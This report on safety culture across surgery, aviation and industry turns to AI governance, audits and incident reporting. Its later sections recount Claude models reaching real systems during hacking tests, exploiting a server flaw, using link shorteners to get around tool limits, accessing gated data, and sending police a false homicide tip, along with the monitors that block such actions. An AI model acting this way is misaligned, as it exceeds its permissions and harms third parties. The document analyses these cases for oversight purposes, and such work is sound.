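The most common explanation for the Ontario result is that hospitals treated the checklist as a formality. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, did not believe them, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues themselves considered poor adherence and the lack of required team training as possible reasons for the result.

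Box-ticking is a plausible explanation for the checklist's failure in Ontario. But crediting the checklist for every success and blaming the hospital's culture for every failure would make the theory impossible to disprove. A proper test would measure culture first, predict which hospitals will benefit, and then count complications. Nobody did that in Ontario. The closest substitute was a comparison of early and late adopters, which assumed that early adopters were keener on the checklist. The early adopters did no better, though adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm.

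Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2013) surveyed operating theatre staff at one Norwegian university hospital before and after the checklist was introduced, in a controlled study titled *Impact of the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist on safety culture*. They found significant changes in only two aspects of culture and concluded that the checklist had a "rather limited impact". So complications fell in the Norwegian trial without the improvement in culture that its researchers had expected. But the researchers saw teams pausing, introducing themselves and holding briefings, and they suggest that such behaviour may come first and deeper changes in culture later.

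The best evidence on the other side comes from the original eight hospitals, seven of which surveyed their staff. The average score for teamwork and safety rose only from 3.91 to 4.01 on a five-point scale, but complications fell most in the hospitals where scores rose most. With only seven hospitals, one or two unusual ones can create this pattern. Staff may also have answered more positively because they had noticed their patients doing better.

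Comparing completed with skipped checklists doesn't settle the question either. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where the odds of death fell only among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist. Commitment to the checklist may explain this, but a team may also skip the checklist because it is racing to save a patient who is bleeding to death. Such deaths would make skipping the checklist look more dangerous than it is.

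In a later analysis of the Norwegian trial, Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues looked for a more ordinary mechanism, in which using the checklist well improves patients' care and so prevents complications. Scotland's experience also suggests that checklists can help as part of a larger safety programme. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, surgical deaths there fell by 36.6% in relative terms with a national programme that included the checklist, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery.

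The checklist probably prevents harm where teams now complete basic steps they used to miss. Blaming its failures on poor culture is mostly a way to explain them away after the fact.

### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Intensive care patients often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme to prevent these infections in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. Staff washed their hands, covered themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided inserting catheters in the groin where possible and removed catheters that patients no longer needed. The programme also tried to improve each unit's safety culture and let staff stop a doctor who skipped one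 of these steps, except in an emergency.

The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units then recorded no infections. A follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, found that the low rates lasted. But the programme had no comparison group, and it introduced three things at once: the procedures, the culture work and the power to stop a doctor.

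England tried to repeat the success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, although units varied widely in how they detected, diagnosed and reported them. Such differences can create false improvements. For example, if a unit still has ten infections but tests less and finds five instead of eight, its recorded rate falls by more than a third.

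Infections fell by 60%, but Julian Bion and colleagues, who evaluated the programme in 2013, found that the decline did not speed up after units received the training. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care were falling in parallel. Bion's team concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals, which had been under pressure to reduce infections for years. A before-and-after study like Michigan's could not have detected such a trend.

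A randomised trial of a similar programme in 45 American intensive care units (Marsteller and colleagues, 2012) gives better support for the Michigan approach. The infection rate fell from 4.48 to 1.33 in units that started at once, and from 2.71 to 2.16 in units still waiting to start. The first group had more room to improve because it started with a higher rate, but the waiting units also improved once they started. The package as a whole therefore seems to work, but the trial could not show what the culture work added, because every unit that got it also got the procedures.

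Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues have offered a social explanation of the original success, in which staff in the units felt part of a shared effort and came to see infections as a problem they could solve. They called it an "ex post theory", meaning one built after the event. A trial could test it by giving every unit the five procedures and only a random half of them the culture programme.

### Training crews to speak up

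Airlines began training crews in teamwork around 1980, after investigators found that many crashes involved a captain who had missed a problem and a junior officer who had noticed it but not insisted. The training, known as crew resource management, teaches captains to invite challenges and other crew members to make them. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of it in 2001 and found that crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but the reviewers could not tell whether it made flying safer.

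Aviation became much safer over those decades, but airlines also acquired better engines, simulators and warning systems. Crashes were already too rare for an airline to compare the crash rates of trained and untrained crews. The evidence therefore covers the effect of training on crews' behaviour but not on crashes, and most trials of AI training have the same limitation.

Complications are common enough in surgery to allow a better comparison. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010) studied team training at US veterans' hospitals. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had completed the programme and by 7% at the 34 that had not. The hospitals were not randomly assigned, and the trained teams also adopted checklist-guided briefings. Still, Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original study of eight hospitals, the checklist studies that found large effects either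 included extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists; Ontario required no formal team training.

### Reporting the accident that nearly happened

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport and descended too early. Some weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

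The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. This is an early form of "just culture", a policy that protects people who report honest mistakes but still punishes recklessness. The crash that prompted the system also led regulators to require alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, so later safety improvements cannot be credited to culture alone.

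Protecting people who report safety problems clearly leads more of them to do so. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect aviation staff who filed reports, and reports from air traffic controllers rose steeply. Showing that reporting prevents accidents is much harder, because the number of reports depends on honesty as well as on danger. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson found that better-led hospital nursing teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A manager who rewarded the units with the fewest reports would therefore have favoured teams that were less open about their errors.

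Fear is a plausible reason for not reporting errors, but surveys are a weak way to study what causes that fear. *Understanding nurses’ and physicians’ fear of repercussions for reporting errors* examined how it relates to support from leaders. The data came from a single 2006 survey in which the same people described both their fear and their leaders, which can make the link look stronger than it is.

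Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators discounted the incidents because they were so confident in the machine's design. The case for confidential reporting rests more on examples than on trials, but the examples are good. A single report can reveal an unknown hazard, and a reporting system costs little.

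### Do good climate scores prevent injuries?

Industrial researchers use a simpler method, surveying staff about safety climate, counting injuries and checking whether the two are related. A better safety climate usually goes with fewer injuries, but it matters which was measured first.

Injuries can lower safety climate scores, so a survey taken after an accident can link poor climate to injuries it did not cause. For example, a shelf might collapse through bad luck in one of two equally safe warehouses, hurting three people. If staff there later rate their managers 3.1 out of 5 and staff at the other warehouse give theirs 4.0, a researcher will find more injuries where the climate is worse, although the injuries caused the low scores. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of Ethiopian construction workers, acknowledges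 this problem in its data, because its survey covered climate and past injuries at the same time.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, separated surveys of safety climate taken before injuries from those taken after. Sharon Clarke (2006) found that climate was consistently linked to accidents only in studies that measured climate first, which favours the view that climate influences accidents. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) also found that climate predicted later injuries, but past injuries predicted climate more strongly. Climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Among the aspects of climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

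Surveying staff before counting injuries doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. If one of the warehouses has old forklifts, its staff may give low scores in January because they know the forklifts are dangerous, and the forklifts will then injure people in July. A course that raised the scores wouldn't fix the forklifts. Climate surveys may therefore be better as a warning than as a target, because staff often know about hazards that managers have missed.

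To show that culture causes safety, someone has to change the culture and see whether injuries fall. Dyreborg and colleagues found modest short-term effects. They also describe an earlier review of the construction industry, which found limited evidence that a broad safety campaign had prevented injuries. Culture seems to matter somewhat, but much less than its advocates tend to imply.

### Can a well-run organisation avoid disaster?

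Small average effects could hide a few organisations whose cultures prevent disasters altogether. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to prevent disasters this way. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant did dangerous work with very few serious accidents, and the group called them high-reliability organisations.

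These organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones, train constantly and give authority to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can halt landings if the deck looks unsafe. In a story these researchers often tell, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and the next day he commended the sailor in front of the crew.

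Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in, and their parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee. Managers face conflicting demands because unforeseen interactions require people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires strict central control. Perrow thought society should abandon a few such technologies, including nuclear power.

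The Berkeley group argued that aircraft carriers resolve the conflict by following strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to expertise when operations speed up. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He sided with Perrow, although he had expected the record to favour high reliability theory because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. He found a long series of alarming near misses, some involving safety devices, and an organisation that had often hidden or explained away its mistakes.

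Neither theory is easy to prove wrong. Perrow's followers can say that a complex system with no disasters just hasn't had one yet, and admirers of a high-reliability organisation can decide after a disaster that it was never highly reliable. The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations for their good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and had accidents anyway.

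The dispute is more useful as a guide to design. Nancy Leveson and colleagues have pointed out that air traffic control is safe partly because its designers loosened the coupling, by keeping aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A bank can likewise hold an AI agent's payments for an hour, because even an attentive clerk could not stop a mistaken payment that went out within a second.

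### Does talk of culture hide power?

In *Taming Prometheus* (2009), the sociologist Susan Silbey objected to explaining accidents by safety culture. She argued that such explanations usually focus on the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, and leave out inequality of power and conflicts between legitimate interests inside an organisation. For example, a nurse may care deeply about safety and still say nothing, because the surgeon can damage her career and the hospital earns more from a full operating list. Sending her on a course about speaking up would wrongly treat her own attitude or behaviour as the problem.

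Evidence from Chinese hospitals fits this objection. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports observations of 860 operations at five hospitals. Teams completed 79.8% of the checklist overall, but nearly all of it at the one hospital where a roving inspection team could impose sanctions. When a nurse led the check before the first cut, teams were less likely to complete the items that depended on the surgeon. Staff across China said they valued the checklist, so attitudes alone don't explain the difference. The study did not test whether the inspected hospital harmed fewer patients. Inspections can also produce the empty compliance that Leape suspected in Ontario, and Kroll and colleagues warn that incentives can lead people to treat risk management as an end in itself.

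Advocates of safety culture can reply that a good account of culture already includes power. Michigan's programme gave staff the authority to stop a doctor, so it did not rely on nurses' courage alone. In the meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues, the aspect of climate that best predicted injuries was a judgement about management, not about workers. Formal power also depends on culture, since the authority to stop work is of little use if everyone knows that people who use it will suffer for it.

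The reply succeeds, but it involves a large concession. A culture programme should therefore begin with three questions that posters and values statements don't address: who can halt the work, who pays for the delay, and what happened to the last person who objected.

### What carries over to AI

The policy researcher David Manheim thinks safety culture will be critical for AI, because audits and standards become box-ticking where people don't care about safety. He also lists reasons why the methods of other industries may not transfer to AI. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on people other than those responsible. Safety cultures elsewhere depend on routines such as checklists and drills, which suit known dangers. AI developers also inherited habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that prize speed.

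Manheim contrasts AI companies with airlines, nuclear operators and hospitals, where he says everything stops for a safety problem, but this overstates how consistently hospitals put safety first. Before the eight hospitals in the first study adopted the checklist, their staff completed all six basic safety steps for only 34% of patients. The hospitals improved despite these poor initial habits.

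His point about feedback is stronger, though it applies to some uses of AI more than others. Michigan's intensive care units could count infections every three months and see whether they were improving. A deployer whose staff use AI to process insurance claims can do something similar, because mistakes are frequent and somebody can check a sample of finished claims. It could also copy the Norwegian design by introducing a new checking procedure to its departments in random order, preferably across many more than five departments. Ontario's experience suggests that it should count errors itself and not rely on departments to report their own compliance.

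An organisation learns very little about the risk of a catastrophe from the fact that it has never happened. Suppose a developer has released 30 models without a disaster. If every release carried the same risk, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 10% per release. The releases also differ, since each model can do things that the last one could not. Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence, as they do in aviation, if people recognise them. A pilot knows what a near collision looks like, but an engineer who sees a model behave strangely in a test may not know whether it was a near miss or a quirk. Manheim suggests that developers look for future risks through formal risk analysis, red teaming and audits. These can provide some of the routine that a safety culture needs, but they have no record of preventing disasters.

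Safety practices are harder to maintain when tools change quickly, even where feedback is good. Surgeons still use a checklist from 2008 because the ways a sponge gets left inside a patient haven't changed. An AI model's typical mistakes may change before a programme as long as Michigan's could show results. Authority to stop the work and protection for people who report problems should stay useful for longer, since neither depends on what the current model gets wrong.

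The hardest obstacle on Manheim's list is disagreement about the risks themselves. A surgeon and a nurse may argue about whether the checklist wastes time, but both regard an infection as a failure. Staff at an AI developer may disagree about whether a given danger is real, so a precaution that some find sensible may seem a pointless delay to others. Like the internet companies that set error budgets, they can agree before a test which result would postpone a release, even if they still disagree about the danger.

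## Do organisations follow their own rules on AI?

An AI developer's promise to postpone a release after a bad test result is harder to keep than to make, especially when a competitor has just launched, and people outside the company can seldom check whether it was kept. Much of what the public knows about developers comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's unusually detailed disclosures in 2026 describe how it looked for its own failures but took months to find some of them. Organisations that deploy AI are easier to study because researchers can survey their staff, many of whom admit to breaking the rules.

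### What employees admit

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page, and 58% of the workers said they intentionally used AI in their jobs. The New Times reports that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and that 56% made mistakes at work because of AI.

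TechInformed reports that nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that breach company policy, for example by uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT. Yet only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*. If both figures describe the same workers, some must have broken a rule that was not about AI, such as an older confidentiality rule, and others may have had no written rule in mind. The business school's own summary is less specific, saying that almost half of workers use AI "inappropriately".

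The 66% who admit to using unchecked AI output may include people who check nearly everything and occasionally skip an unimportant email. The figure is little evidence of how often people skip checks or how much depends on them, though Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reported it as showing that most employees "don't fact-check" AI results before using them at work. The 56% figure for mistakes has the same weakness, since a mistake could be a misspelt name or a wrong dose.

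People have reasons to hide bad conduct, so the true figures may be higher. KPMG sells advice on governing AI and stands to gain from alarming results, though university researchers led the study. Companies that sell software for detecting unapproved AI have a stronger interest in such results, and their surveys are better treated as leads than as measurements. The Melbourne survey responses are also two years old, from a time when most workers used AI to draft text or look things up. A worker who gives an agent access to her mailbox can now break a confidentiality rule without pasting anything into an AI tool.

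### Bans and approved tools

In March 2023 Samsung allowed staff in its semiconductor business to use ChatGPT and warned them to be careful about what they entered. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, employees had pasted in confidential source code and the contents of an internal meeting. In May the company banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company-owned devices.

The employees were apparently trying to fix faulty code and write up minutes. If the company banned chatbots on office computers, they would still have that work to do and could still use a chatbot on their phones. An approved chatbot that keeps data inside the company would let them do the same work without the leak. In the hierarchy of controls this is substitution, which safety engineers generally expect to work better than a warning. The argument is good, but someone would have to measure whether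 an approved chatbot does prevent more leaks than a ban or a warning.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* offers tentative evidence from a Ponemon Institute study of 600 organisations that had suffered breaches. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper controls on who could use the AI. On average, a breach cost organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use about $670,000 more than it cost those with little or none.

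These numbers do not show that controls or policies prevent incidents. To interpret the 97%, a reader would need to know what share of organisations without an AI breach lacked the same controls. If that share were also 97%, the controls would have made no visible difference. The study included only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach. The extra cost may have another cause, because a company that can't keep track of its staff's software is probably slow to notice intruders. IBM also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells security products.

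An employer could get a better answer by introducing an approved AI tool to its departments in random order and counting the confidential files sent from its network to public chatbots. Network records would be more reliable than a questionnaire, although they would miss anything staff typed into their phones.

### A rule against overruling the machine

Surveys like the Melbourne one attribute rule-breaking to employees, while a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth alleges that management made it risky for employees to follow the rules.

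In November 2023 the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. They allege that the company set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the software's prediction, and disciplined or dismissed those who missed it, even when a patient needed more care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool helps plan care, and doctors decide on coverage under the criteria of Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

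The best-known number in the complaint is the estates' claim that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show whether the other 9,980 denials include thousands of mistakes or very few.

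If the allegation about targets is true, the problem was pressure from the employer rather than automation bias. A nurse who knows that a prediction is wrong but follows it to keep her job doesn't trust the machine too much, so a course on AI's limits would not help her. In the formula for human review, a reviewer who may not change anything corrects no errors and introduces none. The final error rate is then the AI's own, although the company could still tell a regulator that a person reviewed every case.

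An inspector could check whether reviewers are free to depart from the software by looking at how often they do. If they almost never do, either the software is nearly perfect or something is stopping them. The inspector could then ask what happened to the few who did depart from it, and whether their pay depended on a target.

### Ordinary precautions against AI-assisted attacks

Computer security offers some evidence that routine practice still matters when the technology is new. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers use AI agents built on software originally designed for testing an organisation's defences. The agents search exhaustively, work quickly and cost little to run, but they exploit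 old weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs. The NCSC judged that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

This judgement comes from an agency that investigates attacks, and it is more neutral than a vendor's. It implies that many of the victims had not taken precautions that security staff have known about for years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. Before AI agents, an organisation could neglect an old server for years and, with luck, not be attacked through it. An attacker using agents can search everything overnight and find that server, so the gap between the written security policy and the actual state of the servers is now more dangerous.

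However, the judgement covers only attacks the NCSC knew about. The agents are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing. The agency also did not compare organisations that follow best practice with those that don't. Its view may date quickly, since in December it warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. The cases support keeping systems patched and keys secure, which will also limit the damage an organisation's own agent can do. But they concern criminals' use of AI, so they provide little evidence about whether staff check a chatbot's answers.

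### Can developers police themselves?

Developers also write rules for themselves, and commercial pressure can make those rules hard to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Unnamed people told Fortune the following year that the team never received anything close to that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was a party to the dispute, but his account of struggling to get computing power is consistent with Fortune's report. Chips used for safety research are unavailable for training or running products, and the resulting delay is obvious immediately, while the benefit of the research may never be visible.

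Secrecy makes companies' promises about AI safety harder to enforce. OpenAI publicly promised its safety researchers a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but outsiders could not see how it allocated its chips. Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as guarding their work from rivals and thieves and protecting users' privacy, but secrecy also protects a manager who drops a safety test without announcing it.

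Shared assumptions are a problem even where everyone means well. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself. But as CyberScoop explains, a setup error by the partner that built the tests had left the machines connected to the open internet. Anyone who suspected the machines might be online could have found out in a minute, but staff had little reason to check something that everyone around them took for granted.

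The case for relying on insiders is nevertheless strong. Only the developer holds the full records of what its models did, and only its engineers can quickly retrain a model or shut off its internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that no regulator could have run without the company's help. An automated scan searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. However, Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, so a blind spot they share could have gone unnoticed in both the original test and the review.

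### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes less serious cases on real websites. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for opening web pages. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task.

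In the case that attracted most attention, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general.

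So Claude did not clearly break its instructions. The people who wrote the list had not thought of a murder inquiry. A longer list would help a little, but a test that picks pages at random will eventually reach a case the list doesn't cover. It would have been safer to use software that blocked every form submission, or copies of web pages that could not send anything outside the company.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
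|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gets into a real system during a hacking test, and Anthropic does not notice |
| July | Anthropic begins reviewing transcripts |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three hacking incidents, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and its wider search |
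| 7 October | Anthropic tells Philadelphia's police about the tip |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report on the less serious cases |

Eighty-one days passed between the tip and the call to the police, who described the delay in detecting and reporting it as "unacceptable". Anthropic took part of that time to find the tip and the rest to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, and a deadline for notifying victims would shorten the second. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the company searched for severe incidents first and milder ones second. That order is sensible, but it meant the police had to wait while the company looked for worse incidents.

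Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an officer. The recipient's spam filter had prevented the harm. Without it, detectives could have spent those weeks looking for a witness who didn't exist.

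Anthropic's disclosure was largely voluntary, and the police would probably never have discovered the tip on their own. Anthropic told each government agency involved and briefed the White House. But Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs in which the behaviour occurred. Without a rate, nobody can tell whether Claude's conduct is improving or how it compares with that of other companies' models. A developer that searches hard and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that does neither, just as the better-led nursing teams recorded more medication errors.

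Anthropic began making corrections before October. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October findings, the company changed its training and cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

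Cutting the connection is the strongest of these measures because it removes the hazard. But a developer can't fully test an agent meant for the web without web access, and pressure to reconnect will grow with each release. The company says new tooling blocked every case in the report, but its engineers already knew about those cases. A harder test would have other people devise the tricks and decide whether the program had passed.

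After the hacking incidents, Anthropic promised to approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in line with a "blameless postmortem culture", according to CyberScoop. This approach resembles a just culture in how it treats staff, and it avoids the easy option of blaming the partner. The outsiders whose systems Claude entered may still want to know who was responsible.

### What outside auditors add

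Outside scrutiny helped in 2026 before any auditor had reported. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, including the January incident, from tests that had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Developers still choose much of what auditors see. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Anthropic announced an agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The timing doesn't establish Anthropic's motive, since such agreements take longer than a day to negotiate. But auditors who need a developer's permission to examine its models have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

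Auditors make mistakes too. AISI tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report and no longer enables internet access by default. Both public bodies and companies had evidently underestimated what the models would do with a live connection.

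Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat each had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a different system, in which auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to surprise checks of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

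This is rare evidence that changing who pays the auditor reduces harm. The finding would probably apply best to AI audits that use repeatable measurements, such as error rates or leaks of private data. Gujarat's inspectors knew what to measure and had a legal limit to compare it with. An auditor checking whether a model would deceive its developer doesn't know what to measure and has no legal limit to apply, and making the auditor independent will not solve either problem.

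A legal duty to publish audits may result in very few being published. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because it applied only if a tool substantially assisted or replaced human judgement, and each employer decided for itself whether its tool did. This discretion makes the law hard to break and nearly impossible to enforce from outside.

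### Duties to report incidents

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to report the worst incidents. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

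Neither duty would clearly have applied to the false tip. California's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, while the EU's covers both serious harm to people, property, the environment or essential services and breaches of fundamental rights. A message that ends up in a spam folder is a near miss, and in aviation that would be a reason to report it, because the next one may get through.

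California's reporting period also starts at discovery, so a company that searches slowly can obey the law and still report long after the incident. A developer that took 70 days to notice an incident and ten more to report it would meet a 15-day deadline. A strict reporting duty might even discourage searching, since a developer can't be late in reporting something it hasn't found. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive not to search by requiring developers to keep transcripts and search them at set intervals.

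Lowering the reporting threshold would bring in near misses but also many trivial reports. Mild cases could instead go to a confidential body like the one that receives American pilots' reports. That body would need engineers who can read a transcript and tell a warning sign from a harmless oddity. California's office is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, which may give the first indication of how often developers use the legal channel.

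### Protecting people who speak up

An employee may know about a failure that the company has decided not to report. In 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company then dropped the terms and said it had never taken anyone's shares. In June that year a group of current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

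California's Act partly fills that gap. It bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell those who use it what is being done about their reports. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

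Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees who report wrongdoing are useful and that protection alone may not be enough. Alexander Dyck and colleagues (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of them, more than the financial regulator did. In healthcare, where the law lets a whistleblower share the money the government recovers, employees revealed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But most of the employees who gave their names said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities, and a reward would at least compensate them.

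Fraud usually leaves invoices that an outsider can check, but an engineer who thinks a safety test was too easy has only a professional opinion, which colleagues may sincerely reject. Her case would be stronger if the company had written down beforehand what counted as a failure, because she could then report a broken rule instead of a disagreement. California's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a colleague in another team who comes across an alarming transcript may not be covered. A nurse at an insurer who believes a target forces her to deny care is certainly not covered, and would have to rely on ordinary employment and healthcare law.

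## Do professional and public norms hold?

A nurse pressed to deny care may refuse, even if no whistleblower law protects her, because she believes other nurses would refuse too and would think less of her for giving in. Norms like this can affect conduct where inspectors never check, but they depend on beliefs that can change quickly. The best-documented test of such norms in the use of AI comes from the legal profession. Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before chatbots existed, yet since 2023 courts have caught hundreds of them citing cases that an AI tool had invented.

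### What turns a rule into a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri set out an influential account of norms in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In it, people prefer to follow a norm only if they believe that enough of the people around them follow it, and that enough of those people expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. A lawyer who would check every citation even if none of her colleagues did is acting on a personal conviction rather than a norm.

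A rule can exist without either belief. Suppose a firm's handbook requires its 100 lawyers to check every citation. Twenty always do, twenty never do, and the other sixty check only if they think at least 70 of the 100 are checking. If they think so, 80 lawyers check and the belief is correct. If a few scandals convince them that hardly anyone checks, only 20 do, and that belief is also correct. The rule is in the handbook in both cases, but it is a norm only in the first.

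In a 2009 experiment, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao had people choose how much money to share with a stranger. When participants got conflicting information about what earlier players had done and what those players thought people should do, they tended to follow what the earlier players had done. So publicity about misconduct can backfire. Lawyers who read about a fine for fabricated citations learn that courts punish the practice, but also that their colleagues engage in it.

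### From one case to more than 2,000

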